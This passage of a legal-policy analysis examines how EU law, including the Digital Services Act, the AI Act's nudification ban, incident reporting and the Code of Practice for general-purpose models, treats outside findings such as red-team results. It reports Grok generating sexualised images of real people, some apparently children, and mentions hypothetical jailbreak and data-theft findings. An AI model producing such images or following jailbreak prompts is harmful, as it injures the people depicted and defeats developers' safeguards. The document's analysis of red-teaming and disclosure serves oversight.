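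It is harder to build a case on findings about a model's tendencies. Even where a finding concerns a risk the Act lists, as VOTING and WEAPONS do, the Commission would have to show that the company failed to assess the risk properly or take reasonable measures against it. The VOTING trials would be good evidence that the chatbot has a fault, but not that the company neglected a risk to society. The Commission would also want to know how many voters were exposed and what the company had done about it.

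### The December 2025 decision against X

On 5 December 2025, in its first non-compliance decision under the Act, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches. It found that X misled users by selling its blue "verified" checkmark to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were. It also found that X's public archive of advertisements lacked information that researchers need to detect scams and other harmful campaigns, and that X obstructed researchers who were entitled to public data.

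On the third point, the Commission ruled that X's terms of service unlawfully prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. It also found that X's application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The ruling covers the collection of public data on a very large platform and does not protect someone who bypasses a model's safeguards.

The Commission gave X 60 working days to say how it would stop the deceptive use of the checkmark, and 90 working days to submit an action plan on advertising and data access. The EU accepted X's proposed measures on 15 July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is also trying to have the fine overturned, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has announced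 it will join the effort.

The decision is a form of legal compulsion, but the process was slow. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and told X of its preliminary findings in July 2024. The case took about 31 months from opening to an accepted plan, even though part of the evidence was in X's published terms. The plan was approved two years too late for a researcher who wanted X's public data to study the European elections of June 2024.

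The decision also requires only limited changes from X. It should make it easier for outsiders to produce findings about X, but it does not oblige the company to respond to them. It did not settle whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of its service.

### How outsiders counted Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Some of these people were children. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could collect and count them.

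AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined about 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, so the problem went well beyond a few shocking examples.

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December. Scaling up the results, it estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

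Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which the count does not quite support. An estimate of 23,000 implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The researchers also had to judge ages by eye, and a sexualised image of a child is not legally abuse material in every country. These limits do not make the finding much less serious, because even 19,000 would mean more than 1,700 sexualised images of apparent children a day.

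### What X changed, and who had acted by then

The main events took less than four weeks, all in January 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images. French ministers referred the matter to prosecutors. |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. |
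| 9 January | X restricted image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok. |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announced an investigation. X said that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. |
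| 22 January | The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its estimate. |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok. |

X made both changes before the Commission opened its case. The Commission's order of 8 January required X to preserve evidence, not to alter Grok. So the Digital Services Act did not force either change in the way that the December decision forced X to submit an action plan. X may have acted partly because it expected a European case, especially after being fined a month earlier, but other explanations are at least as plausible.

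By 9 January, X faced an official deadline in India, a criminal referral in France and worldwide press coverage. By 14 January, two countries had blocked Grok, and losing access to a market is a more immediate penalty than a European investigation that might take years. Because these pressures overlapped, it is impossible to tell from the dates which of them worked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate cannot have caused the second change, because it appeared eight days later. Earlier counts, including the one by AI Forensics, could have contributed.

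The changes were also incomplete. The first still let paying users use the feature. After the second, Reuters journalists tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, including when they told it the person had not consented. Some of those tests took place after the Commission opened its investigation.

### The Commission's investigation of Grok

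The proceedings that the Commission opened on 26 January concern X's duties as a platform. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm connected to gender-based violence. It is also examining whether X carried out the required risk assessment before it launched those functions. At the same time, the Commission extended its 2023 investigation to cover X's planned move to a recommender system based on Grok.

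Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. She argues that X had to include it because each of the three variants of Grok that X offers is either part of X's own service or a "related system" under the Act. If the Commission agrees, the omission would be a breach in itself, regardless of how many harmful images Grok later produced. Such a decision would also prevent other companies from leaving an AI product out of their assessments by describing it as a separate service.

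Her second criticism is that X's reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages and keeping children off the platform. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item", because X considered its controls sufficient. That assessment was about X's defences against people who upload such material, and it is much less convincing for a platform whose own chatbot can make it on request.

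The 2025 audit did not expose the omission either, because BDO had declined to reach a conclusion on risk assessment. Outsiders who looked at Grok's public posts produced the evidence that the formal system had missed.

By early December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation opened, the Commission had not reached a final decision. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the case as a test of the whole Act, arguing that if the Commission cannot secure consequences over images of child abuse, it will struggle with contested subjects such as disinformation. The argument has some merit. It should not take long to establish whether X assessed Grok before launching it. But the Commission may also have to prove that X's safeguards were inadequate for the risk, in a decision that can survive a court challenge from a company already contesting its last fine.

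### The ban on "nudification" tools

While the investigation continued, the EU banned AI tools that undress people. The European Commission had not included such a ban in its November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents national governments, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament included a similar prohibition. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the agreement to the worldwide outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Outside evidence had helped to produce this legal duty in less than a year, before it led to a decision in the investigation under existing law.

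The text is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and child sexual abuse material. A developer may not put a system on the EU market if producing such material is its intended purpose. A general image generator is also prohibited if two conditions are both met:

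- Its design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
- It lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result reliably and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

The last few words make outside findings directly relevant under the law. Suppose a tester finds a reusable prompt that makes an image generator undress people in ordinary photographs, and reports it to the developer. If the developer does nothing, it may no longer have adequate safeguards, and the system may become illegal to offer in the EU. A report from a stranger can therefore trigger something close to a duty to correct the problem. The tester would need to show that the result is reproducible, since a single odd image might not meet the first condition.

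The developer keeps some discretion over corrective measures, and the tester has no right to a reply. According to the recitals, the measures must be reasonable for the particular system and take account of how the developer released it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block a prompt for everyone, while one that has published the model's weights cannot recall downloaded copies. The recitals list filters, refusal training, abuse detection and a channel for reporting problems as possible safeguards.

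Testing can be legally risky, particularly where it might create child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals, the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming and evaluation, but this depends on whether national law recognises a defence. Good intentions may not protect a tester in a country without a clear one.

The ban applies only to sexual and intimate material, so it would cover none of the four invented findings. Like the example above, WEAPONS involves a reusable prompt that defeats a safeguard, but a developer who ignores the finding does not break the ban.

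National authorities enforce the ban, but the AI Office is responsible for some AI systems, including those built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* says that individuals and organisations can complain to these authorities or go directly to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with a limit of 6% under the Digital Services Act.

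Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools has started unevenly. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the law, but closing websites whose operators may be outside the EU will probably take longer than changing one well-known chatbot.

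Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed the ban or should have enforced the rules it already had. Her doubt is reasonable for Grok on X, because the Digital Services Act's duty to assess and reduce risks applied to X well before the first images appeared. But the Act's risk rules do not bind the maker of a small nudification app, no matter what an outsider proves about it. The large services through which people find such apps are covered, and on the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading.

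## Incident reports and corrective action under the EU AI Act

The nudification ban requires safeguards that correct "reported misuse". The AI Act's older rules on faulty systems do not mention reports from outsiders, so it is less certain whether an outside finding can trigger them. Most of these rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

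A developer of a high-risk system must report serious incidents, but this duty arises only after something has gone wrong in the world. The developer must also correct a system that does not comply with the Act, even if the system has not harmed anyone. The duty to correct begins on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### What counts as a serious incident

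Article 3(49), which appears with the Act's other definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, treats a malfunction or other event involving an AI system as a serious incident if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
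- serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "leads to" exclude most red-team results, which show that a system can fail but not that the failure has had one of these consequences. If nobody has used the prompt in WEAPONS to hurt anyone, there is no serious incident, however dangerous the model's answers are. EMAIL does not qualify either if the only inbox that leaked was the tester's.

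The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "malfunction" broadly, to include any function that does not perform as intended and any system that falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. Examples include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. A tester can therefore prove a malfunction, but can seldom prove its consequences. The Commission notes that the OECD calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard" and reserves "AI incident" for actual harm. The Act's incident rules have no category for hazards.

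The draft's test for causation is broader. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it, even if a human decision came in between. In one example, a recruitment system discards well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the applications that pass. The Commission would exclude harm from users' unexpected errors, but not harm from misuse that the developer could reasonably have foreseen.

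A test result comes closest to meeting the definition in the fundamental rights category, where the breach of law itself counts and nobody has to be injured. The Commission would narrow this category to infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", arguing that authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious. The Commission's draft only partly answers this criticism, because it does not specify how many people a large-scale infringement must affect.

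### Deadlines and duties after an incident

Article 73, as amended (European Commission, *Article 73*), requires the developer of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it occurred. This authority is the national body that enforces the rules on products. If the AI Office supervises the system, the developer reports there instead. The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that are part of a very large platform or search engine.

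The developer must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline depends on the harm. The table compares these deadlines with those in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models.

| Event | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, models with systemic risk |
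|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, which affects people in several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

The reporting deadline under Article 73 runs from the day the developer or, where applicable, the deployer "becomes aware" of the incident. The Commission's draft does not define this phrase, but one of its examples suggests that awareness can come from somebody else's report. An operator of essential services, such as a power company, might notify its own regulator of a severe disruption under the EU's cybersecurity rules. If the developer learns of that notification and of its AI system's role in the disruption, the Commission would treat the event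 as a serious incident, provided that the disruption is irreversible. A developer unsure whether it is irreversible should file an initial report anyway. This helps researchers who tell a developer about harm that has already happened more than it helps those who report a test.

Deployers must inform the developer of a serious incident immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours. If the developer does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the developer's obligations. University teams and journalists have no similar procedure for passing on what they know.

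After reporting an incident, the developer must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the incident's causes. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Article 73 imposes these duties, including the duty to report, only after a serious incident.

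### Incidents involving general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) separately requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most advanced class, to track and document relevant information about serious incidents and "possible corrective measures", and to report it to the AI Office without undue delay. The wording does not require developers to adopt any of these measures.

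According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to take corrective action on serious incidents. Their initial report describes the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and what they intend to do, "if anything". They then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

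The final report must include a root cause analysis and any related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as near misses. An outsider's earlier warning about a jailbreak could therefore end up in the report, but only after the jailbreak had contributed to harm. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That might reassure companies that avoid putting faults in writing for fear of liability, although it does not stop an injured person from suing.

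Incidents in 2026 raised questions about what the reporting duty covers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported in July that senior Commission officials had called on developers to monitor their systems for security risks after hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that the Act may not have required a serious incident report that OpenAI filed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission had questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November. Because specialists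 can doubt whether the duty covers real hacking incidents, researchers can hardly rely on it to cover a test result.

### The duty to correct a system before it causes harm

Article 20 is much more useful for outside findings because it does not require an incident. Its text, in the European Commission's *Article 20*, contains two duties for developers of high-risk systems:

- **Correct:** A developer that considers, or has "reason to consider", that its system does not comply with the Act must immediately take the necessary corrective action. It can bring the system into compliance, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system.
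- **Investigate and inform:** If the system presents a risk as defined in Article 79(1), which concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, and the developer becomes aware of that risk, it must immediately investigate the causes. It must also tell the authorities about the non-compliance and any corrective action.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a developer can have a duty to investigate before anyone has been hurt.

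An outsider may still struggle to show that a system does not comply, because the Act does not require systems to be faultless. The European Parliament and Council say the requirements for high-risk systems address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, and vulnerability to attack. Developers must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases likely to cause harms such as unlawful discrimination. A large disparity in a test suggests that these practices are missing or have failed, but the developer could reply that they were sound and that some disparity remained despite them. The tester would have little evidence to rebut this, because they can see the system's outputs but not the training data or internal records.

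### Whether an outsider's report can trigger Article 20

The wording of the duty to correct in Article 20 favours outsiders who report problems. A developer can have reason to consider its system non-compliant without having reached that conclusion, and the article does not limit where the reason may come from. If a developer could avoid the duty by leaving outside reports unread, the phrase "have reason to consider" would add almost nothing to "consider".

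Article 72 strengthens this argument by requiring developers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or from "other sources" (Springlex, *Article 72*). Under Article 3(25), the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A careful outside test is an obvious source of such data, and a developer that discards credible tests is arguably not monitoring its system "actively and systematically", as Article 72 requires.

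Article 72 does not oblige developers to open a reporting channel or reply to anyone, and the monitoring it requires need only be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. It could use this guidance to explain what developers should do with reports from outsiders.

Under Article 20, a developer should investigate a risk with the "reporting deployer" "where applicable", which implies that the developer can also learn of a risk in other ways. A developer that wanted to ignore an outsider could argue, though fairly weakly, that Article 20 covers only deployers' reports because it mentions no other informant, and because lawmakers referred to reported misuse in the nudification ban when they amended the Act in 2026 but added nothing similar to Article 20.

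The developer has a better argument about the words "becomes aware", because an unverified claim from a stranger is not knowledge. The tester may have used an old version, changed a setting or tried the system on a task the developer never intended it for. At DEF CON, the judges sent most reports back at the first review, even though participants had been told what a successful report required. If every such claim obliged a developer to notify the authorities, the authorities would receive the flood of unhelpful reports that the Commission's incident guidance is meant to prevent.

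The two duties may therefore require different amounts of evidence. A detailed report that the developer can reproduce probably gives it reason to consider the system non-compliant, if the fault relates to one of the Act's requirements, but a vague complaint does not. The developer might become aware of a risk only after confirming the result. Oddly, the more demanding duty would then have the lower threshold, because it requires only "reason to consider" and not awareness.

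A developer that refuses to check a credible report would find it hard to claim later that it did not know about the problem. Researchers can help rebut that claim by recording which version they tested, how often it failed and when the developer received the report. But no court or authority has yet had to decide how much evidence is enough, because Article 20 does not apply until December 2027.

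### Complaints to an authority

If the developer does not respond, the researcher can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority under Article 85, which is open to any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, complainants do not need a specific interest in the case, so a researcher can complain about a hiring tool without having applied for a job.

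The authority has to consider the complaint but need not act on it. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* says that complaints "shall be taken into account" in market surveillance and that authorities handle them under their own procedures. It does not require the authority to open an investigation, reach a decision or give the complainant reasons, though a national procedure might offer more. The authority has seven days to take measures after a developer reports a serious incident, but it has no deadline when an outsider reports a dangerous fault.

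The AI Office has similar discretion over the systems it supervises. Under the 2026 amendments, it "may" use its powers after a complaint. However, if a national authority sends it a reasoned request to assess a suspected infringement, it must reply within four months, either saying that it intends to use its powers or explaining why it will not. A researcher can therefore trigger this duty by persuading a national authority to make such a request, but the reply goes to the authority.

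The AI Office opened an online complaint tool in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), anyone can use it to report alleged infringements by developers of AI systems that the Office supervises. Companies that build systems on general-purpose models have a separate channel for complaints about those models. This distinction could matter for WEAPONS, because a researcher who finds the prompt in a public chatbot has found a fault in a system, but one who finds it in a bare model may not be able to use either channel.

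A complaint also has to allege an infringement. For most high-risk systems, there is not yet much to infringe.

### The postponement and the exemption for older systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay affects the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and most of their developers' obligations, including Article 20.

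Articles 72, 73 and 85 are in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone. The incident rules formally apply from August 2026, as the European Commission announced in September 2025. But Articles 72 and 73 bind only developers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. An authority therefore probably could not penalise anyone under either article before December 2027.

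Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market when the new rules begin only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model, so a vendor can keep selling an unchanged product to new customers. It does not affect the Act's prohibitions, such as the nudification ban. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, but there is no such deadline for a tool sold only to private employers.

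The exemption could also discourage repairs. A vendor that redesigns an old hiring tool to remove a bias might bring the tool under the Act. A small correction would probably not count as a significant change in design, but a serious fault may need a larger correction.

### HIRING and VOTING under these rules

Suppose a vendor first sells the tool in HIRING in January 2028, and a university team sends the vendor the results two months later. The team wrote the CVs itself, so no one was denied a job because of the test, and it was not a serious incident.

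However, the results suggest that the tool has been treating real applicants in the same way. At the rates in the test, it would select 300 of every 1,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group, compared with 500 if it treated them like the other group. If employers interview only the people it selects, this closely resembles the Commission's example of indirect harm. If the vendor confirmed large-scale discrimination in its customers' data, it would have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and would then have to investigate and correct the fault. The deadline could be two days if the same discrimination were occurring in at least three EU countries. The vendor and the authority might disagree about whether the reporting period began with the team's email or with the vendor's confirmation.

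Article 20 applies even if the vendor has not identified a rejected applicant. Recruitment is a high-risk use, the Act's requirements address bias, and a gap of 20 percentage points is large enough to give the vendor reason to consider the tool non-compliant. If it is, the vendor must act immediately, for example by retraining the tool or disabling the ranking function. The vendor could still argue that the CVs were not comparable, or that the employer's settings caused the gap. To argue either convincingly, it would have to examine the finding, which most voluntary disclosure policies would not require.

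If the vendor had first sold the same tool in November 2027 and never significantly changed it, Article 20 would not apply, no matter how strong the evidence was.

VOTING might not trigger any of these duties. Annex III covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose depends on what the developer states in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. A general chatbot that answers questions about voter registration is not intended to influence elections, so it is not high-risk on this ground. Articles 20, 72 and 73 would not apply even if the chatbot gave false instructions in all 100 Spanish trials.

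If the chatbot runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, Article 55(1)(c) requires the model's developer to report serious incidents. But nobody missed a vote because of the trials. Even if real voters had followed the false instructions, the developer could argue that a wrong answer did not infringe any EU obligation that protects fundamental rights.

The Act's definition of a widespread infringement looks more promising because it includes unlawful conduct that is "likely to harm" the collective interests of people in several countries. The Commission's draft cites the functioning of democratic institutions as one such interest. But the Commission would require a report only if the infringement also qualifies as a serious incident, and Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. Unless the chatbot is part of a service designated under the Digital Services Act, the researcher would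 have to look for a remedy in the AI Act's other duties for general-purpose models.

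## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers

VOTING falls outside the high-risk rules because a general chatbot has no electoral purpose. But the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. These rules depend mainly on how capable a model is rather than what people use it for. Developers of the most capable models must look for large-scale risks and reduce them, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. An outsider who reports a fault has no right to a reply, but a developer that ignores a serious finding may be breaking the law.

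### Which models pose systemic risk

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate other models, using criteria such as their test results, number of users and access to tools.

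The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring these models into compliance if they put them on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since foreseeable harm is enough, a test result can be evidence of a systemic risk. But the developer of the chatbot in VOTING could argue that much weaker chatbots also get election rules wrong, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

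### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 sets out the extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, they must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" from developing, selling or using the model. Finally, they must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

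The duty to evaluate a model is a duty to assess. The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is also a duty to correct, because a developer must reduce a systemic risk once it is found, whoever finds it, though the developer can choose how. The cybersecurity duty is of limited use to outsiders because it protects the model from theft and tampering, whereas the attacker in EMAIL steals the user's data and leaves the model alone.

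Article 55 does not specify which outsiders should test a model or what a developer should do with an outsider's report. A voluntary code supplies most of that detail.

### Where outside evidence enters the Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can comply with Article 55. Its safety and security chapter asks each developer to adopt a framework describing how it manages systemic risks and, before releasing a model, to write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify the developer's conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. Outside evidence can affect this process at several points.

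| Part of the Code | Operative words | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release (Appendix 3.5) | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" | Assess |
| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | "adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access" | Assess |
| Identifying risks (Measure 2.1) | "taking into account" monitoring results and information from the AI Office or its scientific panel | Assess |
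| Reasons for release (Measure 7.2) | "whether and how" outside evaluators' input informed the decision | Explain |
| Outside reports (Measure 7.4) | "any available reports" from outside evaluators and security reviewers | Report |
| New assessment (Measure 7.6) | "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification no longer holds | Assess and report |
| Unacceptable risk (Measure 4.2) | "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary" | Correct |
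| Security reports (Appendix 4.5) | "secure communication channels for third parties to report security issues" | None beyond receiving the report |

Before release, both the developer's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model. The developer must give the independent evaluators suitable access, information and time, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

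After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and, where available, to its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The developer must also give them access to the version with the fewest safeguards. This would let evaluators measure how much dangerous knowledge the safeguards block, which is hard to judge from outside. The developer chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

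Developers that sign the Code promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing or publication. In turn, evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. The procedure cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

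This is stronger than most of the voluntary safe harbors that companies offer, but it seems to cover only evaluators the developer has selected. Someone who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account would still depend on the company's own policy. The Code lists anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and support for independent research only as examples of monitoring methods, which a developer must "take into account", so a developer without a channel for safety reports could still comply if it monitored the model well in other ways. The commitment to provide a channel for security issues is firmer, although the developer can replace it with another measure that achieves the same purpose.

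The duty to explain is also fairly weak. In its Model Report, the developer must tell the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators' input affected its decision to release the model, or justify not using any. It does not have to answer each of the evaluators' recommendations, whereas the Digital Services Act requires a large platform to answer each of its auditor's. The public may see only a summary, which the developer has to publish only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

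A developer must update its Model Report and carry out a full new risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include near misses and developments suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. The Code does not require the evidence to come from a selected evaluator, so a stranger's report could count. The developer should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, and must send the AI Office the new report within five business days of approving it. For its most capable models, the developer must normally provide an update every six months even if no such problem arises.

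Evidence that safeguards have become materially less effective can also force the developer to review its whole framework, and it may affect newer models. If a developer has skipped outside testing because a new model is as safe as an older one, a serious finding about the older model can end that model's status as a safe reference. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or put the new one through the steps it had skipped.

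Measure 4.2 is the closest the Code comes to a duty to correct. A developer may continue to develop, offer or use a model only if it considers the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, and assess the risks again. However, the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk. Even if a researcher proves that a safeguard fails, the developer may disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

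The Code always treats four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. WEAPONS falls under the first if the questions concern one of those types of weapon. VOTING does not fit easily under harmful manipulation, because the Code describes that as a "strategic distortion" of beliefs and the chatbot is merely wrong. Developers must consider democratic processes and non-discrimination when they look for further risks, and the Code mentions hallucination and discriminatory bias as possible sources. A developer could therefore count VOTING and HIRING as systemic risks, but could also conclude that neither qualifies.

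### Who signed, and what the signature means

In August 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, listed as xAI, had signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to outside findings about systemic risk. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not on the list.

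The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the board of national representatives that advises it have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. A signatory that follows the Code therefore has a good answer when the AI Office asks how it meets Article 55, but Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code does not by itself prove compliance with the Act.

Developers that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties as signatories, but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under *Article 55*. Meta, for example, has not promised outside evaluators free access or protection from retaliation, so researchers cannot hold it to those commitments. But it must still assess and mitigate systemic risks if its model is classified as having systemic risk. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission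 intends to trust signatories more and send other developers more requests for information.

A signatory that breaks a promise in the Code does not automatically break the law, so the kinds of duty in the table above are not in themselves legal obligations, even for companies that signed. The Commission can fine a signatory for infringing the Act, and a broken promise would be evidence of infringement.

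### How a finding reaches the AI Office

If a developer ignores a finding about its model, the researcher cannot use the AI Office's public complaint form to allege a breach of Article 55, because the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. Even a researcher who found WEAPONS in a public chatbot would have to identify some other breach of the Act to use the form. A separate whistleblower tool is open only to people who work with a developer, who might include contracted testers.

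Companies that build products on somebody else's model have a better route, because Article 89, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, gives them a right to complain about the model's developer. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) confirms that they can allege breaches of Articles 53 to 55. They must send a signed form by email and explain why they qualify, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A researcher could give the evidence to such a company and ask it to complain, but the company may hesitate because it depends on the developer for its own product.

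Outside findings could also reach the AI Office through the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that they serve for two years. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It may include information that the panel gathered itself, so a researcher can write to the panel and hope that it takes up the finding.

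An alert does not oblige the Commission to investigate. Under Article 90, the Commission "may exercise the powers" available to it after informing the board of national representatives. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* has firmer wording, that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals only help to interpret the articles and cannot make an investigation mandatory. The panel does not have to send an alert either, so a finding could convince it without leading to any action.

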